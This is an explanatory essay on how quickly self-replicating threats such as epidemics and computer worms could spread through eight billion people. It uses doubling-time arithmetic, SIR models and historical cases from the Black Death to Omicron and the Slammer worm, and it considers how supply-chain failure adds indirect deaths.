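# How fast an exponential threat could reduce a human population of eight billion, and how supply chains shape the outcome

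## What makes a threat exponential, and how much protection do eight billion people give?

An exponential threat is a danger that grows by multiplying. In an epidemic, for example, each sick person infects others, who infect others in turn. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, grows the same way, and so would a factory able to build more factories. These processes are self-replicating, meaning that their copies make further copies. They interest people who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of disasters that strike a large part of humanity at once, because one of them could start from a single unnoticed case and in principle reach the whole world within months. The number of deaths would depend partly on the process itself and partly on whether food, water, power and trade kept going.

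Here, a global catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within months to years. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) describes this threshold as the most common in the field. Collapse is a lasting loss of most of a society's organisation and productive capacity, which some people survive. Extinction is the death of every human. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the aftermath of civilisational collapse, sets a stricter test for the collapse of civilisation as a whole. Nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government must produce little or nothing at the same time for more than six months.

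Mass deaths do not automatically cause collapse. Rodriguez thinks some regions would keep their systems running if half of humanity died but roads, power lines and the climate stayed intact, though she reports that others expect collapse at that death toll or a lower one. Collapse can also come before most of the deaths, as it could in a long power failure across several continents.

### From one case to everyone

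Not every global danger is exponential. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort dangers by how they reach global scale. An asteroid strike is large from the start. A nuclear war grows in a few big steps, because a handful of people can set a chain of command in motion. An epidemic grows in many moderate steps, and they call this kind of risk "cascading". Apart from escalating conflicts, cascading risks normally grow without anyone choosing the next step, though they tend to give people more chances to intervene. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), add that the speed of a replicator depends on the network it spreads along, such as airports for a pathogen, digital links for a computer worm, or human conversation for an idea that encourages people to repeat it.

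Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Steady growth of a thousand cases a day would take almost 23,000 years to reach everyone alive. Growth that began with a single case and doubled daily would pass a thousand cases on the tenth day, a million on the twentieth, a billion on the thirtieth and the whole human population on the thirty-third.

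For an infection, the doubling time comes from two other quantities. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes; R0 is its value when everyone is susceptible, as with a disease new to humans. The generation time is the average interval between a person's infection and the infections that person passes on. If R is 2, one case leads to two new ones, then four, then eight, and new cases double once per generation. For other values a good approximation is:

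doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a generation time of five days, an R of 3 gives a doubling time of just over three days, an R of 1.5 gives about eight and a half days, and an R of 1.1 gives more than five weeks. At an R of 1 each case merely replaces itself, and below 1 the outbreak shrinks.

The United Nations projects a world population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), a tabulation of UN data. One case becomes 8.3 billion after log2(8.3 billion) = 32.95 doublings, or about 33. Multiplying this number by the doubling time gives the time needed to reach everyone. The result is an upper bound on the speed of spread, because it assumes that every copy keeps copying at the original pace until nobody is left to reach, and that immunity, distance and precautions never slow it. No epidemic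 has ever grown like that to the end.

| Doubling time | From one case to 8.3 billion | From 1% of humanity to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 33 days | 6.6 days |
| Three days | 99 days | 20 days |
| A week | 33 weeks | 6.6 weeks |
| A month | 2 years 9 months | 6.6 months |
| A year | 33 years | 6.6 years |

A large population therefore delays an exponential process very little, because twice as many people adds only one doubling. The human population took from 1974 to 2022 to grow from four billion to eight, but a process that doubled every three days would reach the extra four billion in three more days. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, which adds about a third of a doubling. Even a population of one million allows twenty doublings, so one 8,300 times as large would last only about two-thirds longer. The choice of population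 estimate also hardly matters, since using the figure of 8.2 billion for July 2026 from the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) changes the count by only a few hundredths of a doubling. The starting number matters more, since a process that begins with a thousand cases has skipped ten of the 33 doublings.

The right-hand column of the table is perhaps the more worrying. When a process has reached 1% of people, or 83 million, four-fifths of the time has passed and fewer than seven doublings remain before it reaches everyone. If the number doubles every week, anyone who judged the danger by the count so far would have seen a small problem for six months and would have less than seven weeks left.

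All this holds only while the doubling time stays constant. The doubling time of the human population, for example, has lengthened. In 1963 the world population was growing by 2.28% a year, enough to double it in about 31 years. Had that rate continued, the population would have reached about 13 billion by 2026. Growth has since slowed to 0.83% a year, a doubling time of 84 years, and the UN projects that the population will stop growing well before it doubles again.

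### How many would be left

A population of eight billion gives much better protection against extinction. The same arithmetic in reverse gives the number of survivors at each level of mortality.

| Share of humanity that dies | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 billion |
| 50% | 4.2 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 |
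| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

The first row of the table is the threshold for a global catastrophe, 830 million deaths, which would leave as many people alive as in mid-2015. A toll of 70% would return the population to its 1950 size. Beyond 90%, each further nine in the mortality rate divides the survivors by ten, and it takes almost ten nines to get down to one person. Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the Earth at between 100 and 1,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between the last two rows, with survivors in the tens of thousands or fewer. This is one researcher's judgement, which she calls a first step, and it does not account for a ruined climate or wrecked infrastructure, either of which would make extinction more likely. The outcome also depends heavily on who the survivors are and whether they can feed themselves.

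It would be very hard for a disease to cause the losses in the lower rows. Its direct death toll is the population multiplied by the share of people infected by the end of the epidemic (its final size) and by the share of infected people who die. If everyone caught a disease that killed one in a hundred, 83 million people would die, a tenth of the toll that counts as a global catastrophe. If half of humanity caught one that killed a fifth of those infected, the toll would reach 830 million. Because the product of two shares can't be larger than either share, an infection could kill 99.99% of humanity only if at least 99.99% of people caught it and at least 99.99% of those infected died. A disease that infected everyone and killed nine in ten would still leave 830 million people alive. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* quotes Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician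 who thinks it unlikely that any pathogen would kill everyone, because the human immune system is a broad and effective defence.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given danger causes extinction as a product, p = c × g × e. Here c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe goes on to extinction. A large population can lower e, but it does almost nothing to lower g. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a share of humanity, so it rises with the population, and an exponential process needs hardly any more time to reach the extra people.

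Even there, large numbers protect people only to the extent that their fates are independent. Rodriguez imagines eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. If whatever destroys one group destroys them all, the chance is 99%, and 800 groups are no safer than one. The real chance would lie between these two figures. Eight billion people would therefore be much less safe in constant contact than scattered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accordingly emphasize dispersal, noting that people live all over the planet, some go for months without outside contact, and some have several years of food stored.

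### The speed of killing, and deaths from failing services

The doubling table shows how long a threat takes to spread, but deaths can come later. Suppose that a disease kills everyone who catches it, thirty days after infection. If infections double every week, they grow about twentyfold in those thirty days, so for every person who has died, about twenty have caught the disease. With a doubling time of three days, the ratio is about a thousand to one. The death count therefore reflects how far the disease had spread a month earlier, and if people recognise the threat only by its deaths, it has already been spreading for at least a month. The last deaths would also come a month after the last infections, so the unchecked minimum for a weekly doubling time would be about 37 weeks instead of 33.

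A threat can also spread as far as possible without directly killing anyone. A computer worm might infect every vulnerable computer, but people would die only if it disabled computers that ran systems they needed to survive.

Direct deaths are those the process itself causes, such as deaths from the infection. Indirect deaths come from failing services, as when someone who never caught the disease dies because the hospital has closed or because the water pumps or food deliveries have stopped. Avin and colleagues observe that technological systems such as those for food and health help keep the human population at its current size, which implies that fewer people could live without them. Jehn and colleagues describe how a severe pandemic could remove essential workers, break supply chains and cause famine, and conclude that total deaths could far exceed those from the disease itself. They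 argue from this mechanism and give no measured ratio of indirect to direct deaths.

If the argument is right, however, the earlier arithmetic is less reassuring than it seemed, because people can die indirectly without the process reaching them. The final size of an epidemic therefore does not limit the total toll, and everyone could be in danger before 33 doublings have passed. An epidemic that stopped at a tenth of the population could kill many people outside that tenth if it included enough vital workers, the people without whom food, water, power, transport and health care stop. The pace of indirect deaths would depend on how long stocks last and how quickly repairs come, and the doubling time would affect it only at the start.

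### Exposure and vulnerability

Specialists in disaster risk describe this difference in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can strike. *Vulnerability* (2017), from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to harm. Jehn and colleagues note that some researchers add response as a further component, since a society's response can lessen the damage or make it worse.

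In an epidemic, the pathogen is the hazard, and people who meet its carriers are exposed to it. Poor health and full hospitals make people vulnerable, and so does dependence on deliveries that sick drivers cannot make. Exposure can fall while vulnerability rises. For example, an island that closes its ports lowers its exposure to the disease but becomes more vulnerable to shortages if its fuel comes by sea. The figure of eight billion is, at most, a count of the people who could be exposed. It doesn't measure how vulnerable they are, which depends largely on how they live.

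Most people live close together. According to *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 45% of the world's 8.2 billion people lived in cities in 2025, 36% in towns and only 19% in rural areas. These figures use one definition for every country. Under countries' own definitions, 58% of people are urban, compared with the 81% in the UN's cities and towns, mainly because national statistics class many of the UN's towns as rural, above all in South and Central Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Most city dwellers live outside the 33 cities with ten million or more inhabitants, and 96% of the world's 12,000 cities have fewer than a million.

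Dense settlement probably raises both exposure and vulnerability, because townspeople meet more strangers and few of them grow their own food or draw their own water. About 1.6 billion people live in rural areas by the UN's common definition, and 3.4 billion by national definitions. Either figure is thousands of times larger than the numbers at which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes likely. But rural people are not necessarily self-sufficient, and a farmer who buys seed, fertiliser and diesel depends on some of the same supply chains as the city.

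## How fast have diseases and computer worms actually spread?

In the five outbreaks below, doubling times ranged from 8.5 seconds to almost two months, and deaths ranged from none to about half of a city's population.

| Case | Doubling time | Time to peak | Share reached | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 56 days in London in 1348 | Months in a city, about seven years to cross Europe | Perhaps 40–85% of people in the places it struck (calculated) | 30–60% in affected parts of England, few or none in some regions of Europe |
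| Influenza, 1918 | 3–5 days (calculated) | Most deaths within four months | From half of humanity to nearly everyone | About 2–3% of humanity, possibly over 5% |
| COVID-19 from early 2020 | 3–5 days at first (calculated) | Deaths peaked in the second year | Poorly known for 2020 | 0.07% of humanity in 2020, 0.2–0.3% by the end of 2023 |
| Omicron variant, 2021–22 | Under 5 days in South Africa | Two to three weeks in one province, about two months from discovery in England | More than half of humanity in four months (modelled) | About 0.03% of humanity in 2022 |
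| Slammer worm, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Three minutes | Over 90% of vulnerable computers in ten minutes | No known deaths |

These figures vary in quality. The two calculated doubling times come from the formula given earlier, using typical values of R and the generation time, because good growth curves are lacking. Others rest on models or on substitutes for death counts, such as the number of wills people wrote.

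### The Black Death

Plague is a bacterial disease of rodents that fleas can pass to people. No record of total deaths in London survives from the 1348 epidemic, so Earn, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Acceleration of plague outbreaks in the second pandemic*, counted the wills Londoners wrote each day, reasoning that people wrote them when they feared infection. In the 1348 epidemic, the daily number of wills doubled every 55.6 days (95% confidence interval 41 to 74 days). For the four London epidemics between 1348 and 1375 combined, the estimated doubling time is 43 days (interval 26 to 73 days).

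Wills are a small sample, mostly from men with property, and in two of those epidemics there were never more than five a week. But wills and burial records both exist for the 17th century, and they show similar growth, which supports the method.

The slow pace fits a disease that had to pass through rats and fleas. Earn and colleagues put the generation time at roughly 18 days, most of which is the time the infection takes to develop in the flea. Combined with the measured growth, that implies an R of only about 1.3. They also considered pneumonic plague, which spreads directly between people through coughing. Its generation time is shorter, so the same slow growth would mean an R of about 1.1. An epidemic with so low an R would have died out after killing at most 15% of Londoners, but about half died. Direct spread therefore can't have been the main route.

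Plague spread between towns much faster by sea than by land. Benedictow, in *The Black Death*, estimates that ships carried it about 40 km a day, but that overland it advanced at most 2 km a day on the busiest roads and about 0.6 km a day on minor ones. A person on foot could travel much faster than that. In each new place the infection had to kill off a colony of rats before their fleas turned to people, and an average of 23 days passed before the first person died. Cold weather slowed the spread further. *The influence of temperature on the seasonality of historical plague outbreaks* reports that modelled epidemics grew only between about 12°C and 21°C.

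The death toll is much less certain than the route. Benedictow estimates that 60% of Europe's population died, or about 50 million of 80 million people. He starts from tax and manorial registers, most of which list only householders who paid tax or rent. He then adjusts the results upward to allow for the poor and for women and children, who died more often. He finds that death rates were remarkably similar from Spain to England.

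Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, object that such totals extend figures from well-documented places to regions with almost no records. They studied pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. Medieval farming needed many workers, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less grain, and its abandoned fields should have turned to scrub and then forest. The pollen shows this pattern in some regions, such as central Italy. In others, grain growing held steady or expanded, which the team takes as evidence of few plague deaths.

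Pollen measures farming, so settlers from elsewhere could in principle have hidden the deaths by replacing the people who died. The team argues that a pre-industrial population couldn't have recovered from such losses within the century they examined, and they found much the same results over shorter periods. Their evidence seems strong enough to reject a uniform death rate across Europe, though it can't provide a better estimate of total deaths.

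*Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* gives a Black Death toll of 30–60% for the affected populations in England. If 70–80% of infected people died, the range Earn and colleagues use for the 14th century, then somewhere between 40% and 85% of those populations must have caught it. The Black Death is the only one of the five cases that may have met the threshold for a global catastrophe. The world then had perhaps 400 million people, so Benedictow's European toll alone would be about an eighth of humanity. If the European toll was half that, whether the Black Death met the threshold would depend on deaths in Asia and Africa, for which the evidence is much poorer.

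### Influenza in 1918

Influenza passes directly from person to person, without the long wait for rats and fleas. Pandemic influenza typically has a generation time of about three days and an R between 1.5 and 2, so new cases double every three to five days. The 1918 pandemic came in three main waves, and *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* places most of the deaths in a four-month period that autumn.

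Nobody could test for the virus at the time, so the number of infections has to be estimated. The same review says that over half of humanity is thought to have caught it. Humphreys (2018) writes in *The influenza of 1918* that it infected nearly everyone alive and made a third of them ill. Fifty million deaths among 1.8 billion people would mean that the virus killed about 3% of those infected if everyone caught it, and nearly 6% if half did.

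The estimated death toll of the 1918–19 influenza pandemic has more than doubled since the 1920s, when it was about 21.5 million. A 1991 recalculation gave 25 to 39 million, and a 2002 estimate gave 50 million with an upper limit of 100 million. In Japan, official death records imply that 0.5–0.9% of the population died. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, distrusted those records and used population counts for each prefecture to estimate how many people were missing. He found losses of about 3.7% of the population, or roughly two million people.

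*The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* cites a roughly fortyfold range in mortality, from about 0.2% in Denmark to 4–6% in Kenya and as much as 8% in one Indian province. The methods behind these figures differ, but some of the differences between countries are probably real. A world average of 2–3% would mean about 170 to 250 million deaths in today's population, well below the 830 million that would count as a global catastrophe.

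### COVID-19 before Omicron

Case counts from the first months of COVID-19 are a poor guide to how fast it spread, because testing was expanding at the same time. Most early estimates of R0 were between 2 and 3, and the generation time was about five days, which together imply that infections doubled every three to five days. The doubling time lengthened once people cut their contacts, partly because of lockdowns, and deaths did not peak until 2021.

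Reported deaths greatly understate the toll of COVID-19. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives 7.0 million reported deaths for 2020 to 2023 but 22.1 million excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected from past trends. Excess deaths were 10.4 million in 2021 and 3.3 million in 2023. They include unreported deaths from the virus and deaths caused by disrupted health care.

Other researchers arrive at similar numbers. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, estimates 5.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 10.0 million in 2021. A later paper from the project, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, attributes 18.0 million deaths to the disease itself over the four years. That is four million fewer than WHO's estimate of excess deaths, but the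 difference doesn't measure indirect deaths, because the two totals come from different methods and excess mortality is a net figure. Twenty countries had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, which offset some of the excess deaths elsewhere.

Even the higher total is less than 0.3% of humanity. COVID-19 would have had to kill almost forty times as many people to reach a tenth of today's population.

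### Omicron

Omicron is a variant of the COVID-19 virus. *SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron variant* dates the earliest known infection to 9 November 2021, in South Africa. The country's daily reported cases rose from 305 on 11 November to a peak of 37,875 on 13 December, doubling every 4.6 days on average. Single-day counts are erratic, but even if a backlog had doubled the peak figure, the doubling time would be only 5.4 days. Early growth was probably faster, because this average includes the slowdown just before the peak.

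The Omicron wave in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg, peaked two to three weeks after infections began to climb steeply, according to *COVID-19 pandemic dynamics in South Africa and epidemiological characteristics of three variants*. The paper's model suggests that 44% of the province's people caught Omicron by the end of February 2022, with a 95% interval of 19% to 75%. The interval is so wide because tests detected only about 4% of infections.

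The worldwide estimate also comes from modelling. In January 2022 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, projected that more than half of humanity would have caught Omicron between the end of November and the end of March, with 125 million infections a day around 17 January. The institute made this projection in the middle of the wave, and it relied heavily on infections that no test had confirmed. Modelled daily infections had risen more than thirtyfold since November, while reported cases had risen only sixfold.

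England has better data because a survey there tested random samples of the population, whether or not people felt ill. *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* uses this survey to estimate that 6.9% of people had Omicron at the peak of the first wave in January 2022. That figure counts only people infected at that time, so the share infected over the whole wave was much higher.

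Omicron spread quickly among people who already had some immunity. Most of Gauteng's population had caught an earlier variant, but the virus had changed enough to reinfect many of them, and it also seems to have passed more easily between people. Existing immunity probably helped keep deaths low. In Gauteng about 0.03% of infected people died, compared with 0.11% in the preceding Delta wave. Worldwide, the Global Burden of Disease project counts 2.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 2022, including deaths from later waves. That is about 0.06% of four billion infections. Omicron was mild for most people who caught it, but it contributed to millions of deaths because it infected so many.

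Deaths also lagged behind the spread, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. In England, *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* puts the peak in admissions on 1 January 2022 and the peak in deaths on 19 January.

### Slammer and ChainDrop

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a worm that infected computers running certain Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

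The worm tried internet addresses at random, so the researchers could monitor parts of the network and estimate its overall spread from the traffic that arrived there. Their best data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, where an equipment fault interrupted the recording after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, so the worm's speed is well measured at first but less so after that. They identified 74,856 infected addresses, which is a minimum because a flaw in how the worm generated random numbers prevented them from detecting some machines.

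Slammer needed about 16 doublings to grow from one machine to 75,000. At 8.5 seconds each, those doublings would have taken less than two and a half minutes, but most of the spread took several times as long. Some attempts reached machines that were already infected or immune. Infected machines also sent so much traffic that they filled the available bandwidth and slowed one another's scanning, so the worm could not search any faster after about three minutes.

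Even limited by bandwidth, Slammer spread much faster than Code Red, an earlier worm that had to wait for replies across the network. Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, roughly 260 times as long as Slammer took. It still infected over 359,000 machines in July 2001, nearly five times Slammer's known total, because more computers were vulnerable to it. Slammer could infect only machines whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released months before.

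Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but it did harm by clogging networks and disabling databases. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same team, adds that data-entry terminals for emergency calls went down in Bellevue, Washington. Neither account mentions any deaths. Moore and colleagues thought the worm would probably have had far worse effects if it had been built to do damage or had attacked more widely used software.

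Self-spreading software now also appears in the shared code that programmers use to build their products. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 5 August 2026 that a worm had compromised more than 400 packages in npm, a public library of such code. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a count more than three times as high and describes the worm as a tool for stealing information. Both articles count compromised packages rather than victims. People and automated systems install the packages in the first article two billion times in a normal month, which indicates how many machines the worm might have reached if nobody had noticed it.

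### From sailing ships to airliners

Unlike a computer worm, a human disease travels with people, animals or goods. At 40 km a day, a medieval ship would have taken 500 days to cover 20,000 km, about half the Earth's circumference. Plague advancing at 2 km a day on good roads would have taken 27 years. An airliner covers the same distance in about a day, so an infected passenger can reach almost any country before feeling ill.

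The difference is smaller in actual epidemics, because a disease still has to multiply after it arrives. Plague left the Crimea by ship in the spring of 1347 and reached southern England about a year later, around 8 May 1348. Omicron reached the United Kingdom within about three weeks of the first known infection in South Africa, but didn't peak in England until January. Aircraft shorten the journey between outbreaks and can start many at once, but local growth still depends on how often people meet and how easily the disease passes between them.

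Influenza spread around the world within months in 1918, before there was any real passenger aviation, and reached some of the most isolated communities on Earth. Even in the 14th century, isolation gave only limited protection. Benedictow names Iceland and Finland as the only regions of Europe certain to have escaped the Black Death, and he attributes their escape to tiny populations and minimal contact with the outside.

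### Did the fast ones kill fewer people?

The fastest spreaders in these five cases killed a small share of those they reached, or nobody. The Black Death killed most of the people it infected, but it took years to cross one continent and may have spared parts of it.

The link between speed and deadliness is weaker than it looks. The 1918 influenza, early COVID-19 and Omicron all seem to have doubled every few days, yet the share of humanity they killed differs almost a hundredfold. The apparent link comes mainly from plague, which spread slowly because it relied on rats and fleas. But when plague returned to London in the 16th and 17th centuries, it doubled about every 11 days, roughly four times as fast as in the 14th century, and nobody is sure why. It probably still killed 30–60% of those infected, and each major epidemic killed about a fifth of the city. Omicron's death rate was low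 partly because people had immunity from earlier infections and vaccines, which they would not have against a new disease.

Four disease outbreaks are too few to show that a fast and very deadly one is impossible, or even rare. If half of all pandemics were both fast and very deadly, four picked at random would still include none of that kind one time in sixteen. These four also aren't a random sample, since two involve the same virus and all of them are famous for how many people they infected or killed.

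## Why has no epidemic reached and killed everyone?

Every epidemic so far has ended with some people uninfected and some of the infected still alive. This happens because susceptible people become scarce, people change their behaviour, distance protects some places, and some infected people survive. Only the first of these is close to a mathematical law, and it protects very few people against a contagious enough disease. The others depend on how people behave and on the traits of natural pathogens, so they could fail.

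### Running out of people to infect

The simplest account of an epidemic is the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model. Everyone starts out susceptible. People who catch the disease become infectious, and after a while they either recover with immunity or die. If s, i and r are the shares of the population in the three groups, then

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

where β is the rate at which an infectious person makes contacts that could pass on the disease, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die. R0 is β/γ.

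As the epidemic goes on, more and more of these contacts are with people who have already had the disease, so R falls to R0 × s. Once s drops to 1/R0, R is 1 and the number of infectious people begins to shrink. With an R0 of 2, this happens when half the population has caught the disease. But so many people are infectious then that they infect many more before they recover, and 80% eventually catch it.

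The final size, z, satisfies the equation

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives an equation for z, the share of the population that catches the disease. If each infected person makes R0 infectious contacts, the average person receives R0·z such contacts. When contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none, and so escaping infection, is exp(−R0·z). The infected share is therefore z = 1 − exp(−R0·z). Because z is on both sides, the equation can be solved by putting z = 1 into the right-hand side, then putting each result back in until it stops changing.

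| R0 | Share infected by the end | People never infected, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.5 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 58 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 380,000 |

Some people always escape infection in this model, but their number falls quickly as R0 rises. Maslov and Sneppen (2017) show in *Severe population collapses and species extinctions in multihost epidemic dynamics* that for a large R0 the share who escape is roughly exp(−R0). They note that the R0 of measles or smallpox can exceed 10 where nobody is immune. At an R0 of about 23, the expected number of uninfected people in the world would be one.

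The final sizes in the table are probably too high for a real disease. The model, as set out in *Bounds on $R_0$ and final epidemic size* (Bizzotto, Ball and Britton, 2026), assumes that each infectious contact is with someone chosen at random from the whole community, and that people who recover stay immune for the rest of the period. But people differ greatly in how many others they meet. If half the population has nine times as many contacts as the other half and R0 is 2, the paper's version of the equation for several types of people gives a final size of 48% instead of 80%. About 80% of the more sociable half catch the disease, but only 16% of the rest. The sociable people tend to catch it early, and once they are immune it spreads poorly among everyone else.

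That comparison holds R0 fixed. If the average number of contacts is fixed instead, uneven contact can help a disease spread. A disease that would infect exactly one new person per case if everyone had the same number of contacts would cause no major outbreak in that uniform population. In the uneven one, its R0 would be 1.64, because sociable people are more likely both to catch it and to pass it on, and 39% of the population would end up infected. The effect of differences in susceptibility also depends on what is held fixed. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, a uniform population has the largest epidemic. If the two populations are matched another way, the uniform one can have a much smaller epidemic. In either case some people escape infection, which *The effect of host population heterogeneity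 on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) proves for a very general family of models.

However, the depletion of susceptible people is only guaranteed to keep an epidemic from reaching everyone if immune survivors or growing distances between people get in the way of new infections. The SIR equations treat dead and immune people alike, although only immune people absorb contacts that might otherwise have reached someone susceptible. The equations still hold if contacts become rarer as people die, which epidemiologists call density-dependent transmission. But if survivors keep meeting one another as often as before, which is called frequency-dependent transmission, a disease that starts with an R0 above 1 and kills everyone it infects will eventually leave nobody alive in the model.

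### Changes in behaviour

The final-size equation also assumes that people behave the same way throughout an epidemic. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that this assumption fails if people take precautions when a disease becomes common, because someone infectious late on is then less likely to infect them than someone infectious at the start.

Fairly small precautions can greatly reduce the number of people infected. *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* simulates a disease with an R of 1.8, which would infect 73% of people if nobody responded. When infectious and susceptible people both cut their contacts modestly, about 52% catch it. The reduction is large because R is not far above 1. If R were 10, the same precautions would leave it far above 1, and nearly everyone would still catch the disease.

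Avoiding contact can end an outbreak, but nothing in a pathogen's biology guarantees that people will do it in time. They may not know they are in danger if the disease spreads before it causes symptoms, and vital workers can't stay at home for long. Avoiding contact also doesn't make anyone immune, so the outbreak can start again when people relax.

### American and Western Samoa in 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic provided a natural experiment on isolation in two neighbouring South Pacific island groups, American Samoa, then governed by the United States, and Western Samoa, then governed by New Zealand. From 23 November 1918, American Samoa kept everyone arriving by ship under observation for five days before letting them land. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) reports that influenza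 did not arrive there until 1920 and caused no recorded deaths among about 8,000 people. Western Samoa lost 19–22% of its population, the worst death rate recorded for any country or territory in the pandemic. At the same rate, American Samoa would have lost 1,500 to 1,800 people.

| Territory | Quarantine of arriving ships | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | None recorded |
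| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days, imposed by Australia | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

The quarantine very probably kept the virus out of American Samoa in 1918. It is less clear why nobody is known to have died when influenza came later. McLeod and colleagues suggest that the virus may have become milder by then, but they found little good evidence for this or any other explanation. Food shortages and a lack of medical help also raised the toll in Western Samoa. New Zealand had no systematic border control but had a far lower death rate than Fiji or Tahiti, so quarantine can't explain all the differences in the table. Poverty, crowding and earlier immunity may account for some of them.

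Elsewhere, most maritime quarantines failed. *Back to the Future*, a review of the lessons of 1918, explains that many countries acted after the virus had already arrived, or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms. Fiji and Tahiti made the second mistake by routinely releasing passengers who seemed well. Slow ships helped the quarantines that succeeded, because an infection on board had often died out before the ship reached port, as *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* notes. Airline passengers arrive within hours, which leaves less time for an infection to die out on the way.

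Even when people travelled by slow ships, very few places escaped the 1918 influenza altogether. In the South Pacific, McLeod and colleagues could identify only the remote Lau and Yasawa Islands of Fiji as having no reported influenza between 1918 and 1922. Isolation protects people only if they close their borders early enough and keep them closed for longer than an infected traveller can go unnoticed. Today's remote communities may or may not be able to do this, and their location alone does not guarantee that they would escape.

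### Immunity, and whether diseases become milder

People who catch the same disease differ in their risk of dying. In 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, and *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* cites evidence that older people had some immunity from earlier, similar diseases. Inherited differences in resistance also make it less likely that one pathogen will kill everyone it infects, but there is no guarantee that anyone would be genetically resistant to a completely new disease.

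Biologists long believed that pathogens also tend to become harmless, because one that kills its host loses the chance to spread. The idea can be put in terms of R0. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, gives the standard formula:

R0 = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

Here S is the density of susceptible hosts, β is the transmission rate per susceptible host, μ is the ordinary death rate, ν is the death rate from the disease and γ is the recovery rate. Each term in the denominator shortens the time a host is infectious.

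Suppose patients recover at a rate of 0.1 per day, so that they are infectious for ten days on average if none die, and ignore deaths from other causes. If the disease also kills patients at a rate of 0.1 per day, half of them die and the average infectious period falls to five days. If it kills them at a rate of 0.9 per day, nine-tenths die and the period falls to one day. The disease must then pass between people ten times as easily as a nonfatal one to keep the same R0.

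Natural selection might favour deadlier pathogens, because a pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host may be both deadlier and more contagious. In the 1980s Roy Anderson and Robert May proposed that selection balances these two effects, an idea called the trade-off theory. *Death is overrated* recounts how this theory replaced the belief that pathogens evolve to be harmless. According to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, selection favours the deadliest strains if transmission keeps rising in proportion to deadliness, but favours strains of intermediate deadliness if the gains in transmission level off. Studies of malaria in mice and people, and of HIV, support the basic link between faster multiplication, greater harm and easier transmission.

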